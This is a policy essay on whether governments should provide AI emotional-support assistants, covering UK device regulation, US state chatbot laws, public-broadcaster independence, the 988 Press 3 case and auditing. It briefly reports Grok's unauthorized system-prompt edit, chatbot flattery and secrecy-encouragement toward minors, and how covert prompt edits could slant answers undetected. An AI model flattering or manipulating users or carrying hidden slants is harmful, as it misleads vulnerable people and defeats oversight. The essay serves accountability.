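A new corporation would find compliance with safety law the hardest part of a health line to copy. Under the UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002, software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating an illness, is a medical device. This depends mainly on the maker's intended purpose, which the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), judges from the instructions and advertising as well as the official description. A chatbot marketed as reducing the symptoms of depression is therefore probably a device, while one built on the same model but marketed for friendly chat probably isn't. South Korea's CareCall would be hard to classify because it mixes health questions with companionship.

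These rules do not cover the general-purpose chatbots that most people use for emotional support. Ahmed told Parliament that ChatGPT and Character.AI are "not regulated as medical technologies" and may give harmful information.

The maker of a medical device must manage its risks, produce clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh them, and monitor the device once people are using it. The amount of outside checking depends on the device's risk class. Makers of Class I devices, the lowest-risk class, self-declare that they meet the requirements and then register with the MHRA. For Classes IIa, IIb and III, an independent approved body must assess the device first.

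The NHS has a second set of rules, which covers health software even when it is not a medical device. The standard DCB0129 applies to the software's maker, and DCB0160 applies to the organization that puts it into use. The maker and the organization must each appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

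One entry in the log for an emotional support assistant might be that a user hints at suicide and the assistant misses it. The maker would list the causes, such as slang or irony, and the controls, such as a test set of indirect statements. The health service would add its own controls, including how fast a human must respond and who covers the holidays. If the supplier changed the model, both would have to revisit the entry. A ministry that ran a chatbot outside the health service could probably avoid all of this paperwork, but its users would lose the protection even though they could describe the same distress.

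### The National Commission and the Airlock

These rules fit older products better than AI, as the British government's advisers have found. The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025, and the Commission took evidence from more than 12,000 people before it reported on September 10, 2026. It found that existing approaches mostly assume that products stay the same and that a regulator can assess them once. It also found that makers classify many AI products as Class I themselves, so regulators know little about their risks, as HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reported. The Commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and wants some of these products to require more than self-registration.

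Its best-known proposal is modeled on the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain put on their cars. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and earn fuller authorization by performing safely with real patients, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Monitoring would continue throughout the product's use, the public could look up a device's safety problems, and the MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers, including fines. The Commission also asked for a way to approve planned changes in advance, so that makers could update a model without restarting the approval process.

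An assistant for people in distress could follow this path fairly easily. The health service might offer it first to patients already on a waiting list for therapy, with clinicians reading every conversation the software flagged, and open it to the public only after months of results. Judging by HTN's account, health providers that can show they are ready for AI would host such early deployments. If so, an independent corporation would need a health service partner to get started, which is an argument for the health-line model or at least for a joint one.

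The recommendations are not yet policy, and the government still has to respond. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy welcomed them, but its *AI has a role to play in improving mental health* (2026) points out that much of the report concerns physical health. A doctor can check a scan-reading program's answer against the patient's later diagnosis, but it is much harder to tell when a conversation about grief has gone wrong.

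The regulators have begun to work on that problem. On November 23, 2026, the MHRA and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments to use, opened the AI in Mental Health Airlock. This is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where developers and regulators try out ways of testing a product before firm rules exist. According to the MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), developers, clinicians and people with experience of mental illness will work out what evidence such products need and which safeguards are proportionate. NICE can also try new methods there without disturbing its live evaluations. The Airlock has only just invited applications, so it has no findings yet. An operator who launched an emotional support assistant now would have to invent many of its own tests.

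### Does a clinical service turn sadness into illness?

The main objection to the model is that health services treat the people who use them as patients. Someone who feels low after a divorce may want an hour's conversation, but a clinical service will tend to offer a questionnaire. NHS Providers describes how this can go wrong with a simple referral tool that sends everyone who scores above 15 on the PHQ-9, a standard set of nine questions about depression, to a specialist service. The tool can't distinguish a new crisis from a long-standing condition that a doctor is already managing. A widow might well score above 15 in the month after the funeral, and the tool would refer her to a specialist even if she mainly needed her sister's company.

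Clinical rules also encourage caution. Managers have to answer for an emergency their assistant missed, but hardly ever for the many people who were given a crisis number when they wanted to talk about their mother. Pathways is designed with the same bias and assumes the worst until the answers rule it out. This is sensible for chest pain, but it would be exhausting in a conversation about loneliness, and the user might go back to a commercial chatbot with no safeguards.

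The British government took the general worry seriously enough to ask an independent review, chaired by Peter Fonagy, to examine the "risks and benefits of medicalisation" (*Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism*). The Centre for Mental Health read the interim findings as evidence of a real rise in distress, especially among the young (*Interim report of prevalence review confirms that rising distress is real*, 2026). That answers people who think the problem is mostly overdiagnosis, but a clinic could still be the wrong place for much of the distress. On October 9, 2026, the day the final report came out, the health department announced that people would no longer have to wait for a formal diagnosis to get mental health support (Healthcare Management, *NHS App overhaul will 'break down barriers and reduce inequalities'*). If the department keeps that promise,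 a health service assistant wouldn't need to diagnose anyone before helping.

The 988 line is the better reply, because it already works this way. Its counselors follow safety standards and will send help in an emergency, but they spend most of their time listening. An assistant could likewise default to ordinary conversation, keep it out of the medical record, and start a structured assessment only when the user says something worrying. The software would have to recognize worrying remarks, however. Too low a threshold would bring the questionnaires back and too high a threshold would miss people, so the health service would have to choose a threshold, publish it and adjust it as audit results came in.

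The objection that this model is too narrow is harder to answer. A health service pays for an assistant from the same budget as surgery, and a manager who has to find savings will probably cut company for lonely people before anything that looks like treatment. Existing services fit this pattern. South Korea's local governments adopted CareCall, and New York's Office for the Aging, rather than a health agency, handed out ElliQ. Clow and Hope call the NHS App a "companion", but they mean that it knows a person's history and suggests the next appointment. A health service that offered company to lonely people would need separate funding that managers could not move to hospital wards in a bad winter.

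## The case against the state as provider

Under both the corporation model and the health-line model, a public body talks to people about their health and moods. Some market economists, civil libertarians and advocates of human care doubt that it should, for different reasons. The economists expect government to build a poor product and push out better ones. The libertarians don't want the state to know its citizens' secrets, and the care advocates would rather fund counselors and home visitors. Any of them could support the regulate-only model, though the care advocates would want far more public spending alongside it.

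### A public option for AI

In *There's something else we should be worrying about*, a column that first ran in The New York Times on May 31, 2026, Klein suggested putting at least one leading AI model "under direct public control". Klein called this a public option, a term from American health policy for a government insurance plan that competes with private ones. The column also proposed buying computing power for universities and public agencies. It imagined a "digital concierge" that would help people with their taxes and find services for them, but it did not propose emotional support.

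A week later Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, replied in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) that government is too slow, citing the tax agency's outdated software and the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal insurance website. A public model "would be obsolete before it was finished". He argued that it would also be expensive, since government would bid for the same chips and engineers as the richest companies in history while legislators fought over where to put the data centers. Somebody would also have to decide which sources the model relied on, so the weight it gave to the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times might depend on who was in power.

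The complaints about speed and cost apply to building a model, which most government assistants don't require. GOV.UK Chat runs on a model from Anthropic, and Nighohossian agrees that government should use AI tools. The shortage of skilled people is harder to avoid. In critical notes on the paper *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Lockwood objected that government can't "invest" its way out of staffing problems. Even a government that uses a company's model needs staff who can write the system prompt, test it and notice when an update has made the answers worse.

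The point about sources and values applies fully to a rented model, because a ministry can change its answers through the system prompt or the list of approved pages. It matters more here than in tax advice, because people ask a health assistant about vaccines and abortion, and a companion whether to leave a husband. Companies have opinions too, but a user who dislikes one company's chatbot can try another. Someone who uses the state's assistant because it is free may have less choice.

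A free government assistant could also crowd out better private ones. If a small firm charges $10 a month for a good companion app and the government offers a mediocre one for nothing, many customers will take the free one. Investors then leave, and customers no longer have a better product to compare with the government's. Adam Thierer argues more generally in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) that competition reveals which ideas work and that state control replaces it with political choices. He was arguing against public ownership of AI companies, in particular Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% stake.

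Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier support public AI, but in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) they warned that under the senator's plan the government would want its shares in AI companies to rise in value and would therefore be lenient with those companies. They prefer a public model that sets a baseline, which private products "must meet or exceed to win business". They concede that Apertus doesn't match the leading commercial models on performance tests, so for now it puts more pressure on companies to be open than to improve quality.

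Neither side has shown what a free public assistant would do to the market. ChatGPT already has a free version, so a government rival would probably do little damage to OpenAI. Small firms that make specialized mental health tools are more vulnerable. But many of them sell to health services, and they would gain a customer if the government bought their products for the public.

### The state as confidant

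The libertarian argument would hold even if the government's assistant were excellent. A mother who tells it that she drinks in the evenings is telling the same state that runs child protection. A company might sell what she said, or lose it to hackers, but it can't take her children. People with the most to lose would hold back the most. Even a small chance that officials read the conversations is enough to make the mother leave out the drinking, and then she gets worse advice.

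This worry predates chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *The AI State Is a Surveillance State* describes a report that President Nixon's health department published on government databases. Its committee was initially enthusiastic about computers but came to warn that automated systems of personal data could cause serious harm, "including infringement of basic liberties".

This argument is stronger against an AI assistant than against the state-employed doctors and nurses people in many countries already confide in. Those doctors and nurses have a personal duty of confidentiality, can lose their licenses, and can refuse an official's request. Software has no such duty of its own, and it can keep a searchable, word-for-word record of every conversation.

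A private provider gives less protection from the state than the argument suggests. The Verge's *AI therapy is a surveillance machine in a police state* (2025), by Adi Robertson, was largely about company chatbots, and warned that one with weak privacy protections would be an "almost irresistible target" for a government looking for ways to discredit its enemies. Officials have to ask the company for a private chatbot's conversations, and the company can go to court. This gives some protection, but a company that wants government contracts may not fight very hard. Schneier on Security's *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI*, which supports public models, also acknowledges the danger and calls for a continuous fight against "both corporate and government desires for surveillance". Storing no conversations would be the surest protection, but it would also remove the notes that the health-line model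 relies on. Much of this argument depends on how governments reuse health data.

### Money for people

The care advocates fear that an assistant will give governments an excuse not to provide human care. The closest published version of the argument concerns American health insurance, so applying it to AI is an inference. Jacobin's *Enough With the "Public Option" Already* (2026), by John Canham-Clyne, calls the public option in insurance a "delay tactic" that looks like a step toward universal care while arguments over the details give the industry another decade or two. A minister asked about an 18-month wait for therapy could similarly point to an app that answers in two seconds at any hour. The app's figures would also look better than those of a charity whose volunteers visit 40 people a week.

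The NHS is under real pressure to fill gaps in care with software. Referrals to NHS Talking Therapies rose from 884,000 in 2012–13 to 1.82 million in 2023–24, while services struggled with staff shortages and insufficient funding, as Hitcham reports in *Adoption of Digital Mental Health Interventions*. So far, though, the NHS has not filled the gap with purchased software. Hitcham's team sent freedom of information requests to every NHS mental health trust in England and every health board in Scotland and Wales, and found that services were paying for 19 digital tools to treat common mental health problems in adults. A 2015 study had counted 48 in England, and only two of those were still in use about a decade later.

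The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because the 2015 study also counted tools that services only recommended or that appeared in an NHS app library, which the NHS later suspended over data security and thin evidence. The record is also a weak guide to the next decade. Older digital programs often had patients work through set exercises, which few people would mistake for a counselor. A fluent assistant is a more convincing excuse for not providing one.

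The disagreement is over what people would get without the assistant. No government is likely to pay staff to phone every older person daily, and an automated call to a widow whom nobody phones now would not replace a human one. The danger of replacing human contact is greater where a human service already exists and its grant is up for renewal. To receive US federal mental health grants, a state must maintain its own spending, a condition called maintenance of effort. A law could attach the same condition to funding for an assistant. That would prevent outright cuts to human services, but if referrals doubled while the budget stayed level, the assistant would take the additional ones.

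### The rules for private assistants

The regulate-only model already exists in part, mostly in American states. Congress has done little, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. An operator must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. It may not let the chatbot talk to anyone without a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring people to a crisis line. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows are minors to take a break. An earlier draft also required regular outside audits, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law doesn't. From July 2027 operators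 must instead report each year how many crisis referrals they displayed. That number won't show how many people the software missed, or whether anyone called.

New York's companion law is similar but applies its reminders to everyone. Operators must tell users at the start, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human (Counsel Stack, *N.Y. General Business § 1702*, 2026). The other main duty is to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal remarks and refer the person to a service such as 988 (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025).

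Illinois regulates therapy rather than companionship. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 reserves therapy for licensed professionals. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions or detect emotions. The state presented the act as a way to protect therapists' jobs as well as patients, so it comes close to what care advocates want. The act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so an app can try to avoid the law by calling itself a wellness tool, much as it can under Britain's medical device rules. Tennessee passed a narrower law in 2026, which Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) describes as barring AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals.

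By July 2026, twelve states had passed some kind of consumer chatbot safety law (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The newer laws go beyond labels and hotline numbers. Oregon and Washington also regulate design and the techniques that keep people talking (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). California's second law, signed in September, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. It sets time limits for minors, requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and brings back independent audits. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

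New York's second law bans 12 types of chatbot behavior toward under-18s, including flattery, encouraging secrecy and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a chatbot that tells a 15-year-old "I'm sorry you had such a bad day" might be claiming an emotion or just being polite.

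| Law | Status | Who enforces it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy act | In force since August 2025 | State licensing department; fines up to $10,000 per violation | The act |
| New York companion law | In force since November 2025 | Attorney general only; up to $15,000 a day, paid into a suicide prevention fund | Mondaq |
| California Senate Bill 243 | In force since January 2026 | Injured people, who can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses if larger | California Legislature |
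| Oregon companion law | From January 2027 | Individuals can sue for $1,000 per violation | Orrick |
| New York minors' law | From January 2027 | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation | LaCasse |
| California's second law | Signed September 2026 | Independent auditors check compliance; companies can face liability for failing to act | Lecher |

### Where the rules stop

People will keep confiding in chatbots even if their government doesn't offer one. British users of chatbots for mental health mainly rely on general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. Most of the state laws exempt systems whose main purpose isn't companionship, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), so they may not cover the products people use most. California's first law is stricter and exempts only bots used solely for tasks such as customer service or research. The strongest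 new protections end at 18. Adults get a reminder that they are talking to software and, if they mention suicide, a phone number.

The Illinois act may spare patients from a bad AI therapist, but it doesn't add human therapists, and someone on a waiting list can still open ChatGPT. A state-provided assistant, however, could draw in people who would otherwise have phoned a friend, and its official name could make them trust it more than they should.

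Regulation also takes away some privacy, which weakens the libertarian case for it. In June 2026 Florida asked a court to make OpenAI verify the age of every ChatGPT user before giving more than basic responses. Mind Matters' *Florida Hails a Surveillance Regime to Corral Renegade AI* (2026) objected that adults would have to give up personal information to use ChatGPT. To limit this loss of privacy, New York's minors' law requires companies to offer a way to prove age without government identification and to delete the age data afterwards.

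None of these laws requires a company to serve anyone, and supporters of public AI see this as a gap in regulation. Klein points out that markets neglect rare diseases because too few people would buy the cure. Companies have similarly little reason to serve an 85-year-old man who has no smartphone and will never pay for a subscription. Liability may even discourage companies from serving the people who are hardest to help. A firm that could be sued over each badly handled conversation about suicide has a reason to end such conversations quickly.

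Governments could fix this without running an assistant. American phone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural and poor households, and AI companies could pay into a similar one. Klein suggests that government instead define the result it wants and guarantee a market to whoever achieves it. In both cases officials would have to decide which products qualified, what those products could discuss and when they had to bring in a human. They would face most of the same decisions as a public provider, with less control over the outcome.

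Care advocates would send the 85-year-old a visitor instead, and that may well be better where there is money for it. New York has passed two of the strictest chatbot laws, but it also gives older residents ElliQ. ElliQ remembers earlier conversations and asks people how they feel, so the state's own companion law appears to cover it.

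## Can the assistant be kept independent of the government that pays for it?

Jeremy Nighohossian objects to a public AI model because its choice of sources might depend on who is in power. Critics have long made the same complaint about public broadcasting. For decades, legislators have written rules to stop governments from pressuring the broadcasters they fund. Those rules have worked fairly well when a broadcaster could take the government to court, and badly when a legislature decided to stop funding it.

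### Europe's rules for public media

The broadest attempt to guarantee this kind of independence is Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act, an EU law that has applied since August 8, 2025. It requires every member state to ensure that its public service media are editorially independent, and it restricts the usual ways governments undermine that independence, through appointments and funding. States must choose the heads of public broadcasters through open procedures and give them terms long enough to act independently. They may dismiss a head early only in exceptional cases, and must give reasons, notice and the right to challenge the dismissal in court. Funding must be adequate and predictable and must follow criteria that the state sets in advance. Each state must also have a monitor, free of government influence, that publishes its findings.

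Enforcement is slow. The Act sets no fines for breaking Article 5. A dismissed director should be able to rely on that article in a national court, and the European Commission can take a state to the EU's Court of Justice, though this often takes years. The Commission opened a procedure against Hungary in December 2025.

Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, found in 2025 that public media faced political pressure in more than half of EU states. Article 5 was too new for this to count as evidence against it, and a broadcaster can face pressure without giving in. But some governments went further. In 2024 Slovakia's parliament replaced the public broadcaster RTVS with a new one, which ended the RTVS director's term years early. In Poland, a new government dismissed the managers of public television and radio in December 2023, arguing that the previous government had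 turned the broadcasters into its mouthpiece. The Polish case shows why safeguards are hard to design. Rules that protect independent managers from dismissal also protect managers whom the last government picked for their loyalty.

Germany has the best record of enforcing such rules. In December 2020 the state of Saxony-Anhalt blocked a rise in the household charge that the KEF, the independent commission on broadcasters' funding, had recommended. The broadcasters went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2021 that the state had violated their freedom. The court put the increase into effect itself. The states then failed to adopt the next recommended increase, due in January 2025, and ARD and ZDF went back to court.

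Article 5 protects media providers, and a health ministry's chatbot almost certainly isn't one. A country that wanted the same protection for an assistant would have to write it into the law governing the assistant.

### The American corporation that Congress closed

The US Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 set up the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private nonprofit that passed federal money to local stations and program makers. The Act barred federal officials from directing or controlling it. Later, Congress began approving the money two years ahead, so that lawmakers angry about one program couldn't cut the budget at once.

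In May 2025 President Trump ordered the corporation to stop funding NPR and PBS, the national radio and television networks, saying their coverage was biased. The corporation replied that it was not a federal agency and did not answer to the president. But in July Congress took back about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years. The corporation announced on August 1 that it would close, most of its staff left at the end of September, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it.

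The ban on federal control gave the Corporation for Public Broadcasting grounds to resist the president, but the next Congress could still cancel its advance funding by a simple majority. Many stations survived on donations and state money. An assistant would have fewer other sources of money. It has monthly computing bills and no tradition of pledge drives, and the people who would miss it most may be too isolated to campaign for it.

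### The BBC's charter review

Britain is now deciding how much protection to give the BBC after its charter expires in December 2027. The UK government published a consultation paper on December 16, 2025, asking, among other things, whether ministers should keep their role in board appointments. It received more than 120,000 responses. On December 8, 2026, Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy promised that the White Paper with the government's decisions would be out before Christmas, according to Inquisitr's *Lisa Nandy says UK considering household levy* (2026).

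Nandy has said that this will be the last charter of its kind and that the BBC will then have a permanent one, but this might change little. At a July hearing of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026), the Conservative MP Damian Hinds asked whether it would make any practical difference. "In practical terms there is no difference," Nandy said, except that the BBC's right to exist would no longer come up for review every ten years, though its remit, structure and funding still would. Hinds pointed out that the BBC would not exist without funding. Nandy accepted that a future government could do "enormous vandalism" and called that the nature of democracy.

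A permanent charter still has some value, because closing the BBC would take a deliberate act, whereas today a government could let the charter lapse. But the Media Reform Coalition's *A permanent Charter is not enough to stop government control* argues that permanence alone would not keep the government from controlling the BBC, and the July hearing supports this.

There is more agreement on appointments. On October 1, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *BBC Royal Charter Review* (2026) called for an end to political appointments to the board. Nandy wants to remove four political appointments and add staff representatives, but would let the government keep choosing the chair, because Parliament calls the minister to account when the BBC is in trouble. The BBC has asked for a transparent and broadly consistent process that includes the chair. The British Broadcasting Challenge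 would hand all appointments to an independent commission. The choice of chair would also be the main concern for an assistant.

Funding is the weakest point in the BBC's independence. Nandy ruled out paying for the BBC from general taxation because of the risk of political interference, but she also resisted having an independent body set the license fee. She argued that the level is "a political decision" because people have to pay the fee. Governments have frozen it in most of the past 15 years and have made the BBC pay for free licenses for people over 75. The British Broadcasting Challenge estimates that the BBC's funding has fallen 30–35% in real terms since 2010. Governments could do all of this without commenting on any program. The form of the funding is also unsettled. In July Nandy said a flat charge on every household would be too much to ask of most families, but in December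 she said the government was considering one.

A government could gradually cut an assistant's funding in the same way, and a minister who disliked the service would never have to say so. Adding duties without more money has the same effect. In September the House of Lords committee on communications told the government that any new BBC responsibilities must come with adequate funding or an admission that the BBC will do less elsewhere (Communications and Digital Committee's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026)).

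The think tank Demos proposes a much stronger barrier in *Cross-party MPs back a stronger, more independent BBC* (2026). Under its "public lock", any charter change that threatened the BBC's future would need supermajorities in all four of the UK's legislatures and deliberation by a citizens' assembly. A standing panel of 100 to 120 citizens would also represent the public in the BBC's governance. Such a lock would prevent something like the American closure if it could bind later parliaments, but in Britain that is doubtful. It might also be too strong for an assistant, because a health service should be able to close a harmful chatbot without approval from four legislatures.

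### The 988 line and "Press 3"

The health-line model has no charter to protect it, so a government can end a service, as the Trump administration recently did with the one for LGBTQ youth on 988, the American crisis line. When Congress set up 988, it asked for a report on how best to serve LGBTQ people, who have higher rates of suicidal thoughts, as a KFF researcher explained in PBS's *Trump administration pulls the plug on suicide hotline for LGBTQ youth*. This led to a service for people under 25, who could press 3 when calling, text "PRIDE" or use an online chat to reach a counselor with special training. It started as a pilot in the fall of 2022 and went nationwide in July 2023. Congress set aside $29.7 million for it at first, then $33 million a year.

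Monthly contacts to the 988 Lifeline's service for LGBTQ+ young people grew from about 2,000 in September 2022 to nearly 70,000 by mid-2025 (NHPR's *Trump administration ends 988 Lifeline's special service for LGBTQ+ young people*, an NPR report). The service handled 1.6 million contacts over its first run. The Trevor Project, a suicide prevention nonprofit for LGBTQ young people, took about half, and six other crisis centers took the rest (ABC News' *988's LGBTQ+ hotline to relaunch* (2026)).

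In June 2025 the administration gave a month's notice that the 988 line's option to press 3 would end on July 17. SAMHSA (2025), the agency in charge, said the line would "no longer silo" these services and would focus on everyone seeking help, including callers who had pressed 3. It also said the money Congress had set aside had run out. A spokesperson told NPR that continuing the option could force "massive reductions" across the whole 988 line.

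The budget figures make it hard to believe that the service had to close for lack of money. It had spent its $33 million or so by June, with about three months of the fiscal year left. At the same rate, the rest of the year would have cost roughly $11 million to $14 million more, or 2% to 3% of the nearly $520 million Congress had allocated to 988. The Trevor Project's Mark Henson said spending had also passed the set-aside in earlier years and the Biden administration had moved money to cover it. Senator Tammy Baldwin, who wrote the law that created 988, said the department had always been free to do this. Costs were rising with demand, so officials may have worried about the following year, but they chose to close the service when they could probably have paid for it. Their announcement also referred to "LGB+" youth, leaving out the T for transgender.

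Congress responded in its fiscal 2026 funding law, which gave $535 million to 988 and directed the department to restore the service, with $33.1 million to pay for it. In February 2026, members of both parties wrote to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. asking him to restore it immediately. In April Kennedy told a Senate hearing, "We are working on getting it up now," according to *Kennedy Confirms Administration Plans To Reinstate 988 Line For LGBTQ+ Youth*. The service had still not been restored on May 7, when members wrote again in a letter published by Rep. Moulton's office (2026).

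In June the department added the condition that the restored service comply with a January 2025 executive order that rejects federal recognition of transgender identities (PinkNews' *Trump administration moves to restore LGBTQ+ crisis line it eliminated* (2026)). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi replied that "executive orders cannot override federal law", as QNotes reported. The contract rules also changed who could answer the calls. Vibrant, the nonprofit that administers 988, accepted applications only from centers that were active members of the network. This excluded the Trevor Project, which was no longer active because the government had canceled its service.

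Press 3, the 988 crisis line's option for LGBTQ+ youth, came back at the end of September 2026, after a gap of 14 months by the count in NJTODAY.NEWS's *988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line restored after 14-month gap* (2026). The head of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention welcomed it as restored and operating. The Trevor Project is not part of the restored service. When a reporter asked what transgender callers could expect, the health department cited "gender ideology extremism", according to The Advocate's *Trump restores 988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line* (2026). It isn't clear whether transgender young people who call will get the service that Congress funded before.

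The Press 3 case is a reason to establish an assistant by statute and not only by contract. The agency ended Press 3 without a vote, and a budget law brought it back, but slowly and with different counselors. The case also shows that a government can run a service as instructed and still dispute what its staff may say, and that kind of dispute is much harder to follow from outside.

### An edit that nobody hears

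Everyone could see that Press 3 had ended. The agency announced it, the menu changed, and the Trevor Project lost half its capacity and told reporters. If 988 had been an AI assistant, officials could have had much the same effect by deleting the system prompt's paragraph on how to talk with gay or transgender teenagers. Those teenagers would still have received fluent, kind replies, but less useful ones. No contractor would have lost work, and the number of conversations, which lawmakers used to defend Press 3, would not have changed.

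An edit like this reaches every conversation at once, and users can't easily compare the answers they get. Something similar happened to a commercial chatbot in May 2025, when Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. People noticed within hours because Grok was replying publicly on the social network X, where thousands of readers saw the same odd answers. In private conversations, each user would have seen only their own odd answer and might have dismissed it as a glitch.

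That edit was also crude. A careful one would shift answers a little and only on some subjects. Suppose a man tells the assistant he feels hopeless because the government has cut his disability benefit. One version of the prompt leads the assistant to mention his right to appeal in most such conversations, and another leads it to talk mainly about breathing exercises. Both replies are sympathetic, and he can't tell that the other exists. If the assistant remembers users and adapts to them, even two friends who compared their answers would expect them to differ.

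Journalists can test for this by asking the same question repeatedly, and they spotted the change in America.gov's answer about the 2020 election within a day. The method works well for blunt refusals, but small shifts take many more conversations to detect because language models vary their answers anyway. A tester would need about 435 conversations before the change and another 435 after it to tell reliably whether the share of replies that leave out the appeal has risen from 5% to 10%. No single user has nearly that many, and a journalist who starts asking after the edit has no earlier answers to compare with.

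Pressure on an assistant can, however, be easier to trace than pressure on human staff. Managers often pressure staff by word of mouth, so an investigator may find nothing in writing. An assistant's instructions are in a text file, which the operator can date, copy and compare line by line with earlier versions. An outsider who obtains the file can check exactly what the assistant was told without relying on anyone's memory. Independence therefore depends much more on outsiders having access than it did for broadcasters, whose output anyone could record.

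### The order on "ideological neutrality"

The US government has already set rules for the answers of the language models it buys. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs federal agencies to buy only models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should give accurate answers and indicate when the evidence is uncertain. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on writing the principles into contracts. A supplier that breaks them can lose the contract and have to pay for shutting the system down.

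Most people would want a neutral, truthful model in a health service, but under the order the administration that buys the model also judges whether the supplier has been neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of ideological dogma, and lists "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts involved. The administration has strong views on these subjects, so a company that wanted to keep its federal contracts would have good reason to make its model cautious about them, including with the teenagers who used to press 3.

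The order applies only to federal purchases, so it doesn't cover private chatbots or bind states such as New York. It could still affect both, because companies find it cheaper to sell everyone the same model than to maintain a separate version for the federal government.

The disclosure clause would help keep an assistant independent. A supplier can show that it meets the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or evaluation results, which establishes that buyers can demand these documents and suppliers can provide them. But the documents go to the agency, and an agency that wanted slanted answers would be the wrong body to check for them. A charter could include the same clause but require disclosure to the public or an auditor.

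### When the supplier's government steps in

A country that buys its model abroad also depends on a government its citizens didn't elect. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until July 1. That same month, an executive order had set up a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to top models, and explicitly said that it did not require licenses. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

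The withdrawal covered only the two strongest models, so a public service using an older one could presumably have continued. But a British charter or South Korean law can't bind the US Commerce Department. Losing the model for 19 days would be a nuisance for people using a chatbot that explains tax rules. If the service phoned people who live alone every morning, they would miss 19 calls, and some would take it personally.

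Britain's public broadcasters already face a milder version of this problem. The Lords committee noted that when the BBC reaches viewers through platforms such as YouTube, it gives up control over how its programs appear, along with audience data and some of its direct relationship with viewers. The committee recommended that the government set minimum terms for such agreements, backed by legislation if voluntary terms fail. A contract for an assistant's model could similarly require notice before the supplier changes or retires the model, though such a clause would not override an export order.

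The surer protection is to keep a second model ready on the operator's own machines, like the open model in the Lisbon experiment, which handled plain information well. Emotional support is harder, because a different model will respond differently to the same frightened person. The operator would therefore need to test the standby in advance and retest it whenever the main model changed. Maintaining the standby costs money every year and it may never be needed, so an operator with a tight budget could easily drop it.

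### What outsiders would need to see

A charter determines who may give the assistant instructions, but only evidence from the running service could show whether anyone else has been doing so.

The simplest evidence of the assistant's independence is the text of its system prompt. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the South Africa episode, so commercial secrecy is a weak reason for a public body not to do the same. A better objection is that full publication could help people get around the safeguards, for instance by showing which phrases trigger a call to a crisis team. The operator could withhold those lines, mark where they were removed and show them to an auditor.

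Publishing the prompt isn't enough, because a new model, a filter that blocks a subject or an edited official page can also change the assistant's answers. The public log would have to include all of these changes, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever requested each one. Most entries would be routine, so an auditor could concentrate on the few that weren't. The auditor should also receive a copy of each entry as it is made, to be able to detect any later alteration.

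An outside auditor needs to check that the published text matches what the service runs. The auditor could put several hundred fixed questions to the assistant every week, keeping some of them secret and using ordinary user accounts so that the operator couldn't give the tester special treatment. The questions should lean toward subjects that are politically sensitive for ministers, such as benefit appeals, hospital waiting times, vaccines and abortion. If the answers changed and the log didn't explain it, the auditor would ask the operator why. Software can do most of this, so it would cost little compared with running the assistant. The auditor would need a budget that the health or culture minister doesn't control, and could perhaps report to the legislature, as public spending watchdogs do.

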